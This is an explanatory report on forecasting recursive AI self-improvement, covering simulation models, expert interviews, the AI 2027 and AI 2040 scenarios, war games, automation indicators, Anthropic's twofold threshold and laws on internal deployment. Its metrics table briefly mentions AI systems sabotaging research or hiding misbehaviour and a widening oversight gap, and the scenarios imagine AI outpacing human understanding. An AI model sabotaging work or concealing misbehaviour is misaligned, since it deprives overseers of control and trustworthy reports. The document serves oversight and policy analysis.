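For a rough comparison, they look at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If uplift rose from zero to fourfold over that period, each point added about 9 per cent. One pass through the feedback loop would then raise research effort by about half, but it needs to double. The comparison is loose partly because the fourfold figure comes from users of Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gain is for Claude Opus 4.8.

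### How firm the result is

The 15 per cent threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates of that rate vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach's team found annual gains of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Chan and colleagues' example uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, or about sixfold a year. Anson Ho's more recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is tenfold a year, counting all kinds of software improvement. The table shows the threshold at each rate, with the other inputs unchanged.

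| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42 per cent |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18 per cent |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 per cent |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9 per cent |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

At the two highest rates, the rough estimate of 9 per cent would be at or above the threshold, but the other inputs would probably change too. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The formula for the return also works only while algorithms improve at a steady rate, so it would become unreliable just as an acceleration began.

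The capability response of 6.5 may be too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips. It is based on the effect of more training compute, and if many algorithmic improvements need large scale to be useful, better algorithms alone would raise capabilities less than extra compute does.

The estimate of 9 per cent is probably also too high, because it treats a fourfold uplift for engineers as a fourfold increase in research effort. If labour is a third of the total, the figure falls to about 3 per cent per point, a fifth of what the threshold requires. The METR survey's range of 1.4 to 2 times gives 2 to 4 per cent even without that correction. These lower figures are consistent with the argument Ramez Naam, the sceptic from the debate with Dvorsky, made in September 2026 that the loop is several times too weak for an explosion.

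However, all of them are averages over a period in which AI tools improved greatly. Suppose, with invented figures, that uplift rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first 10 points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last 6. The average is still 9 per cent per point, but the recent rate is about 16 per cent, slightly above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect of each additional point is increasing, so a low average is weak evidence about the next few model generations.

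They also suggest estimating the missing quantity from what companies spend. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much they contribute, though no company publishes this share. Multiplying the share by a number for how well a better model can replace more copies of a weaker one gives the effect of one index point. Older research puts that number at 0.15 to 0.3. For the effect to reach 15 per cent, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI systems if the number is 0.3, and essentially all of it if the number is 0.15.

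Whitfill and Cunningham, in their note for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Because reasonable changes to the inputs move the result so far, the calculation supports only the modest conclusion that the feedback was probably below the threshold over the past two years. Nobody knows how quickly it is approaching that threshold.

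### Missing data and possible experiments

AI companies could supply much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues consider three gaps the most important: how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how the companies divide their research budgets among people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Outside estimates of training compute have become uncertain for models released since 2024, which makes it hard to tell how much progress comes from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs. Public headcounts mix researchers with sales and support staff. Figures for total spending would also help, but only with a price index, because the price of compute falls every year while researchers' salaries do not.

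Another limitation of existing uplift studies is that they compare people using AI with people working without it, while the calibration depends on the benefit of one more point of capability. A company could measure this by randomly giving some of its researchers a new model for a few weeks while the others keep the previous one.

To find out whether compute is a bottleneck, a company could randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to its research teams. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest replacing some of the people with AI agents. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Scarce compute is unlikely to stop an explosion if doubling only the researchers would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, but it probably would stop one if doubling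 only the researchers would achieve almost nothing.

Ho and Whitfill also want researchers to test how often improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, and to measure how much past progress came from better data. The first test would address both the scale problem that Gundlach's team raised and the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. But running it at the frontier requires a frontier-sized training run, which only a few organisations can afford.

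A reader who commented on the article doubted that such experiments would reveal much beyond what machine-learning research already covers, and proposed instead studying the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as AI models' inability to keep learning on the job. Those studies would help show whether full automation is near, but not whether progress would accelerate once it arrived. Ho and Whitfill themselves don't expect experiments to settle the question, partly because interpreting the results would still require a model of how research works, and that model could be wrong.

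## Simulations, expert forecasts, written scenarios and war games

People who have to plan before anyone has made these measurements must work with ranges. An analyst might think, for example, that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, which allows for both a loop that fades and one that explodes. A Monte Carlo simulation turns such ranges into probabilities. A computer draws one value from the range for each uncertain input, runs the equations with those values and repeats this thousands of times. If progress accelerates in 3,000 of 10,000 runs, the estimated probability of acceleration is 30 per cent. That estimate depends on the analyst's ranges, and extra runs can't correct a badly chosen range.

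### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023, the economist Tom Davidson built a forerunner of today's simulations for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find automation profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year.

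Davidson treated this as a distance to cover at a certain speed. He measured the distance in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the quality of the software. His best guess was that full automation would need 10,000 times as much effective compute for training as 20 per cent automation, although he found anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. He then estimated the speed in stages:

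1. If only human investment drives progress, effective compute grows by a factor of about three a year, and covering the distance takes about 8 years.
2. A more careful treatment of investment, with more bottlenecks, raises this to about 12 years.
3. If AI also speeds up software research, chip research and the wider economy as it improves, the time falls to about 5 years.
4. With random draws instead of best guesses, the median is about 3 years.

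The feedback loops account for the drop from 12 years to 5. The further drop to 3 years comes from how the simulation draws its inputs. It excludes combinations of an easy goal and a long distance, because if AI that can do everything is easy to build, the distance to it can't be very large. Some draws also make AI research much easier to automate than other work. A calculation that uses the best guess for every input can therefore differ considerably from the median simulated result.

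Those results varied widely, with a tenth of the runs taking less than about ten months and another tenth more than 12.5 years. Davidson then adjusted the figures by eye for his published forecast, because the model left out sudden jumps in capability and delays in training and deploying AI systems. His median stayed at 3 years, but he gave a 10 per cent chance to less than four months and another 10 per cent to more than 20 years.

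The model also assumes that the methods of 2020 could have produced fully capable AI with enough computing power, so better algorithms only reduce the computing power needed. It does not represent data. A reviewer of Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a shorter account of the work, nevertheless called the model "still (unfortunately)" the world's best on the subject.

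### How large a software explosion could be

Davidson's main interest in 2023 was the period before AI could do all cognitive work. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), he and Tom Houlden simulated what might happen after AI had fully automated AI research, with the stock of chips held fixed. Three inputs determine most of the result:

- **The initial speed-up.** Full automation makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as before, with a middle value of 8.
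- **The returns to research effort, r.** These range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2.
- **The ceiling.** Software can become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before it reaches its limits. At recent rates, that equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress.

The simulation draws the first two values so that each doubling within a range is equally likely. For instance, a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. Under this rule, r is above 1 in about 58 per cent of draws. Chan and colleagues hold r constant in their worked example, but in this simulation r falls as software approaches the ceiling, so every acceleration ends.

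Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. These figures count progress from software and computing power combined. Because they attributed half of recent progress to software, software alone would have to make six years of its usual progress to match three years of combined progress.

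A simplified version of the model shows how much the results depend on the first input, the initial speed-up. If r is exactly 1 and the ceiling is far away, that speed-up continues unchanged. Making three years of progress in one then requires a speed-up of 6, and making ten requires 20. With speed-ups drawn as described, the chances of exceeding 6 and 20 are about 60 and 17 per cent, almost the same as the published results. The match is partly luck, because some runs of the full model accelerate while others fade or reach the ceiling. But anyone who thinks full automation would make software progress only three times as fast should expect much less acceleration than in the headline figures. Nobody can observe the true speed-up until such automation exists.

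The range for r also combines conflicting views about compute. Its lower end, 0.4, results from Ho and Whitfill's lowest estimate if labour contributes only a third of research effort. A reader convinced that experiments are the bottleneck would therefore have reason to ignore most of the draws.

The ceiling has the least evidence behind it. The estimate comes from interviews in which people guessed how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, and others reviewed their answers. One author agreed, in reply to a reader, that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulated range, and that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions.

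### The AI Futures Project's timelines

These two models concern the speed and size of a transition. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, also forecasts when the transition might begin. Its main milestone is the automated coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

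The original version of the group's current model starts from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of coding task that an AI system can complete. The forecaster decides what time horizon an automated coder would need and estimates how much effective compute would produce that horizon. The simulation then calculates when a company would have that much effective compute.

A forecast depends heavily on the shape of the trend. If a time horizon doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months, twenty take 35 and thirty take 38. The total stays under 40 months however many doublings follow. If today's systems were a thousand times further from the goal, which is about ten more doublings, the forecast might move by less than a year. With steady four-month doublings, it would move by more than three years.

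Much of the criticism of the earlier model behind *AI 2027* concerned a curve of this kind. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a computational physicist, examined that model's assumptions and its roughly 300 lines of code, and thought that most of the objections still applied after the forecasters released an improved version that June. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, calls the accelerating curve weird and unjustified. Its author set the probability of such growth to about zero when experimenting with the code, but still defended the use of imperfect models. There is some reason to expect shorter doublings, since a system that can complete a year-long project may need few new skills for a two-year one. That argument doesn't determine when the shortening should start or how strong it should be.

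The forecasters argued in their defence that publishing the model let people see where the dates in *AI 2027* came from and gave critics something to correct. They later replaced the model, but the new one is also sensitive to the shape of the trend. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the new model has 33 parameters, and that one of them, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters, which makes it easier to find the assumption responsible for its date of about 2032, though it doesn't make that date correct.

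The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* in response to news stories that they thought had misread their new model. They explained that their estimates had shifted gradually. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland had made a similar change. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), published in August, moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. It also extended the model to use evidence on uplift and company revenue, so the model depends less on a single kind of test. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year in three months, which is a good reason not to build a plan around one median date.

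### What AI researchers expect

Forecasters can also ask the people who do AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profit organisations. The 40- to 60-minute interviews covered how AI might automate research, whether companies would release the resulting systems, the risks and what to do about them.

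Seventeen of the 25 researchers described much the same path, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of a research project, and finally completes whole projects by itself. The researchers agreed much less about what would follow. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. At least 11 must therefore have done both, which is consistent because an uncertain risk can still be worth worrying about.

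Eleven interviewees mentioned limited compute as a possible constraint, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of the 15 thought that generating ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be hard. One doctoral student said this might be hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter greatly, even experts struggle to pick out the few, and AI models tend to reproduce what is typical of their training data.

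Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would overcome, although one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a doctoral student's work. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. They also said that colleagues and managers encouraged discussion of the subject, while an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have a reason to impress investors. The difference in views may therefore reflect where the researchers work as much as how AI is likely to develop.

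Twenty interviewees gave a clear answer on who would get to use such systems. Ten expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. The first group usually argued that a released model would help competitors and that serving customers would use up chips needed for research. Those who expected release pointed to the companies' need for revenue. If the first group is right, outside forecasters will lose access to the best systems when their forecasts matter most. Almost all the interviewees favoured more transparency, but they disagreed about whether governments should set fixed limits on self-improving AI.

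These counts do not show what the whole field thinks. About six in seven of the 182 people invited did not take part. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. The first author alone developed the categories for sorting the answers, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classified positions for the charts. The interviews took place before most of the growth in automated research that Anthropic reported for 2026.

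The interviews are not independent of the simulations either, so agreement between the two adds little evidence when both extrapolate the same trend. Several participants cited METR's time horizons, and one planned around a doubling every four months, with perhaps five more doublings before AI could handle 40-hour tasks. That would take 20 months, until about spring 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel for probabilities. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting contests. These dates are much later than Kokotajlo's, but both forecasts could be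 right, because the panel's definition requires AI to beat a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and an automated coder could arrive decades before that. The institute has said that, judging by recent test results, its median expert seems to be underestimating progress.

### *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*

Written scenarios tell one possible future as a story. They try to show who would make which decisions, and in what order, which is hard to learn from a probability. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, imagines AI systems that can carry out research tasks under human direction at the start of 2027. During that year they begin to run open-ended research by themselves, and finally they improve their own abilities faster than people can follow. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down.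 The AI Futures Project said it was aiming for predictive accuracy and did not mean the scenario as a recommendation. It made the scenario concrete and quantitative because claims about the future are often too vague to test, and it invited readers to write competing versions.

That approach let them grade their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged that the quantities it could measure were advancing at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event two years into the story would happen after about three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of *AI 2027*, also credits the scenario with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026.

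This is a respectable record for such a detailed forecast, though the forecasters graded it themselves. The first year's results also cover the least controversial part of the scenario, in which AI tools become better and more widely used. A sceptic could have predicted much of that too. The results hardly test the claim that progress then accelerates beyond human understanding, because that claim concerns later events.

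The AI Futures Project's next large scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. Subtitled "Plan A", it describes what the authors think should happen. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, to 2040. The authors assume that the United States makes only good decisions and that every other country acts as it plausibly would. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarised for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Kokotajlo stressed that the scenario was a proposal and not a prediction.

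Readers can judge such a plan by asking whether each step would work and what it leaves out, but not by waiting to see whether it comes true. One reader replied to the announcement that the plan relies on the unstated assumption that, by 2028, political leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence that is inseparable from rivalry with China. The same reader asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies in the plan, given that it has the legal means and many voters dislike the companies. These objections are useful, and readers would probably not have raised them in response to a general call for international cooperation.

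It is less clear whether the right people will read it. A commenter in an online thread about *AI 2040* suspected that much of the piece was too strange to persuade politicians. News reports also simplify scenarios. Axios' *First look* (2026) described *AI 2027* as a report predicting dire outcomes, although its authors wrote two endings and called the scenario one of many possible futures.

### Ten likely steps

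Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely to come true, because each added event might not happen. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent.

| Chance of each step | Five steps | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
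| 80 per cent | 33 per cent | 11 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 59 per cent | 35 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 77 per cent | 60 per cent | 36 per cent |

Readers tend to find a more detailed scenario more probable, though adding events to a scenario can't raise its probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe asking professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. Forecasters asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave a higher probability than those asked only about a break. The invasion made the story more convincing by supplying a reason for the break, even though a break could also have happened without it.

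The same arithmetic can mislead sceptics. The 11 per cent is the chance of that exact story, and an intelligence explosion could come about in many other ways. If the story includes a foreign government stealing AI software, the AI systems may still go on improving themselves without the theft. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of the outcome only if every step is necessary. The multiplication is a bigger problem for *AI 2040* than for *AI 2027*, because several of the steps in *AI 2040* do seem necessary to its plan. For example, the two governments have to reach an agreement, and inspectors then have to find nearly all of the world's advanced chips.

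The AI Futures Project defends its scenarios by arguing that working events out step by step is more informative than relying on abstractions such as "doom" or "utopia". A writer who has to say what happens next month will notice gaps that are easy to miss in a general argument. Astral Codex Ten adds that *AI 2040* should serve as a minimum standard, so that readers can ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to an outcome at least as good. It also says the scenario will give a government that suddenly faces a crisis a worked-out plan to use. These are good reasons to use scenarios for finding problems, but they are not reasons to believe that a particular scenario will happen. Readers who remember the story without remembering how likely it is will be worse informed than before they read it.

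Writing several scenarios at once reduces that danger. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* builds five by asking whether automated research leads to rapid growth in capabilities or progress levels off, and whether a single actor dominates AI development or several compete. Each scenario has two endings, for ten in all. The Centre consulted outside experts in structured sessions and spoke informally to other scenario projects, including the *AI 2027* team. A planner can check whether a policy would still make sense in all ten futures. But without probabilities, such a set is hard to grade, since one of the ten endings will probably resemble whatever happens.

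### War games

In a war game, or tabletop exercise, players take the parts of governments, companies or other groups and decide how they respond, whereas in a written scenario the author decides for everyone. A facilitator works out the consequences of the players' choices. According to the profile *AI Futures Project*, the group runs such exercises based on its scenarios, with participants from universities, the technology industry and public policy. The *AI 2027* exercise begins at a point in the story when AI is already speeding up research. Participants may play the American president, the Chinese leadership, the head of the leading AI company or the AI systems, and they announce their actions as the months pass.

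*Intelligence Rising* is an older game with more formal rules. Teams representing states and technology companies divide limited resources between developing AI and other aims. Their research unlocks new capabilities, while they negotiate, compete and deal with crises introduced by the facilitators. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. It reports that races between teams tended to destabilise the simulated world, that players often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them robust, and that cybersecurity was repeatedly critical. Unexpected crises sometimes completely changed the course of a game.

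These lessons are plausible, but the games are weak evidence for them. The lessons come from the recollections of facilitators, some of whom designed the game. The rules also produce some of the results. If the rules reward the first team to build a powerful system, players will race, and if they allow transformative AI within a few turns, players will learn that change can be rapid. Players who know that the game ends in the afternoon may take risks that no real president would. War games also helped shape the *AI 2027* scenario, so an exercise that starts from that scenario and ends somewhere similar can't confirm it.

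War games are better at revealing questions nobody had thought to ask. A player acting as a minister may discover that she doesn't know who could order a company to stop a training run, or what evidence she would need before giving the order. One game is enough to find such a gap, and officials can then check whether it exists in real life.

War games can support stronger claims if they include a comparison. To test whether inspections prevent races, an organiser could randomly assign 40 groups to play from the same starting point, half with inspections and half without. If 18 of the 20 groups without inspections race, and only 8 of the 20 with them do, the rule probably affects how people play. It would still be uncertain whether presidents and chief executives would behave the same way.

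## Warning signs and the responses tied to them

A minister deciding whether to order a company to stop a training run, like the player in the war game, needs to know what evidence would justify the order. Somebody has to measure how much AI research is done by AI and how fast AI is progressing, and somebody has to decide beforehand what level calls for action. People outside the company then have to learn when it reaches that level, and someone must be able and willing to respond. Parts of this process existed by late 2026, but the connections between measuring, knowing and acting were weak. AI companies were publishing measurements, and in November Anthropic announced that it had crossed a threshold it had set itself.

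### Indicators of automated research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Some show how much of the research AI does, or how fast AI is improving. Others concern the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. This gap can widen even if AI makes no more mistakes than people do, because automated researchers produce more code and experiments for people to check. The table lists six of the metrics.

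| Metric | Who could collect it | What a rise suggests | What a rise would not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | Companies and outside testers | AI could do more of the research | That AI does so in practice, where goals are vaguer and projects longer |
| Share of compute that runs AI systems inside the company | Companies, or outsiders using rough public estimates | AI is doing more of the work | That the work is useful |
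| Compute as a share of research spending | Companies | Machines are replacing staff | That automation is the cause |
| AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | Companies, through staff surveys | People have less control over the research | That the decisions are worse |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Companies, by looking back at past work | Checking is not keeping up | That AI is less careful than people |
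| Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Companies | The research needs more oversight | That AI behaves worse, since better detection also finds more cases |

None of these signs is reliable by itself. Suppose compute's share of a company's research budget rises from 75 to 90 per cent. AI systems may have replaced staff, or the company may have bought more chips for experiments, as companies were doing long before AI could do research. Replacement is more likely if the number of researchers also falls and the extra chips are running AI systems.

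METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, is the best-known indicator from outside the companies. METR measures length in human working time, by paying programmers to do the tasks and timing them, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. GPT-2's time horizon was about two seconds, and GPT-5's was about three hours. A precise estimate requires tasks on which the model often fails. Claude Mythos Preview did so well that METR could say only that its time horizon was at least 16 hours, which Anthropic reports is near the limit of what the existing tasks can measure. Longer tasks would help, but timing people on month-long projects takes months. The indicator therefore stopped giving precise readings just as companies began to automate longer pieces of research.

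One way Anthropic measures its own automation is by the share of its code that Claude writes. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Both figures are already too high to rise much further, even if automation speeds up greatly. They also don't show who decided what the code should do, and Anthropic says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

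The amount of code has more room to grow. METR (2026) published a formula that converts Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output into a gain in researchers' productivity. The gain depends on how much of their time researchers spent coding before AI, and on how easily extra code can substitute for other work. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, eight times as much code makes researchers about 2.8 times as productive if coding used to take half their time, and about 1.9 times if it took 30 per cent. Both figures assume that the extra code is as useful as the old code.

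Anthropic also estimates the share of its research and development that Claude "leads" with only high-level human supervision, which had reached 26 per cent by August. This share is a better measure of automation than a count of code. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and Claude may account for less than a quarter of the progress if people kept the most valuable parts of the work.

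Anthropic keeps some of its tests the same from one model to the next, which makes the results easier to compare. In one, the model has to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The goal is fixed in advance, so the test doesn't measure how well a model chooses research projects.

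Anthropic tested that kind of judgement by asking various models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The test is therefore better for measuring improvement between models than for comparing them with people.

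OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal, which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. OpenAI wrote the definition and judged the result itself. Such a system could save researchers a great deal of time, but the company might still have to wait for experiments to finish or for senior staff to make decisions.

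### Faster progress and its causes

Analysts can also measure the pace of progress directly, but then they have to work out what caused any change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress even if AI didn't do the research behind it. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, offers another possible explanation for one impressive model, Claude Mythos. He suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it may have benefited from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating.

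METR examined the causes much more closely in the autumn of 2026. For about 11 weeks, Anthropic gave it access to internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed roughly 80 per cent of it to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

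Most of this help came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

The twofold estimate has problems too. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had no confidence in that conclusion. Even if the pace has doubled, that would not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

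### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold at the point where AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. To apply it, Anthropic has to estimate both how much faster progress has become and how much of the change AI caused. METR's central figures put the company slightly below the threshold, because if progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Both figures are so uncertain that careful people could disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

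The table shows how the published assessments changed over the autumn. The September figure comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), and the last two entries come from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A system card is a document that a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

| Assessment in 2026 | Result |
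|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | Progress is at least 1.5 times as fast |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Progress is 1.7 times as fast |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | Progress is about twice as fast |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| Anthropic's filing for its share sale, 10 November | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expects |

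The last two entries are compatible, as Zinner points out, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer, unreleased models, so the difference doesn't mean progress sped up between the two documents.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold months earlier, by mid-July, though it agrees that the models the company had then posed a low risk of catastrophe.

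Part of the difficulty is estimating how much a company's overall progress speeds up when its individual researchers work faster. Anthropic once estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity uplift it was observing. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. If the true uplift were fourfold, Anthropic would be close to doubling its progress by Redwood's estimate, but by its own estimate it would need an uplift of about fortyfold.

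Requiring the change to be sustained also delays the alarm. Suppose the pace doubles on 1 January. At the end of June, the average over the previous 12 months would be only 1.5 times the old pace. It would reach twice the old pace at the end of December, and by then the company would have made two years of progress in one. Anthropic avoided some of this delay by considering the models it expected to build, but outsiders can't check a forecast about models they have never seen.

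OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 sets a much higher threshold for its top level of self-improvement. One way to reach that level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. A company in Anthropic's position would be well short of it.

It is also unclear what should happen once a company reaches a threshold. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that companies have published metrics of automation without proposing levels that would trigger limits. It adds that the metrics Chan and Padarath's team proposed also lack a clear test for when automation has become excessive.

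The risk of false alarms is a good reason not to make a severe response automatic. Suppose, with invented figures, that an intelligence explosion has a 10 per cent chance of starting in a given year, and that an indicator detects 90 per cent of explosions but also gives a false alarm in 20 per cent of the years without one. In 100 such years, it would give on average 9 correct alarms and 18 false ones. If each alarm triggered an immediate pause to stop an explosion, two out of three pauses would be mistakes. It would make more sense for the alarm to trigger something less disruptive, such as an inspection by outsiders, and to reserve a pause for cases that the inspection confirms.

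### Reporting laws and use inside companies

Outsiders may not notice that AI research has sped up. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that the automation of AI research will happen almost entirely out of public view, and probably not as one recognisable event. It compares the public to a bystander who may not notice much difference between a car passing at 200 miles an hour and one passing at 300.

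Companies often give the AI systems they use internally fewer safeguards and more access than the ones they sell. An internal system may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. Users and independent researchers can report problems with a released model, but not with one they have never used. Kwon and Casper examined how far recent laws make up for this. The table gives their main findings.

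| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover use inside the company? | Yes, but it does not define "extensive" internal use | Yes, with the same missing definition | Probably, but nobody has tested this reading |
| What must companies report regularly? | Confidential summaries of risk assessments every quarter | Confidential summaries of risk assessments every quarter | A general safety framework; detailed reports only when a model goes on the market |
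| How soon must they report serious incidents? | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The duty applies throughout a model's life, even without a release |
| What is missing? | Independent checks and a register of developers | Independent checks and protection for whistleblowers | Independent monitoring of changes to internal models |

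The New York law takes effect only on 1 January 2027. It is uncertain whether the European law covers internal use, because it applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use" but exempts those developed and used solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) also concludes that internal use could bring a system under the Act unless this exemption applies. Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not count as scientific research. A company might disagree, and the boundary remains untested.

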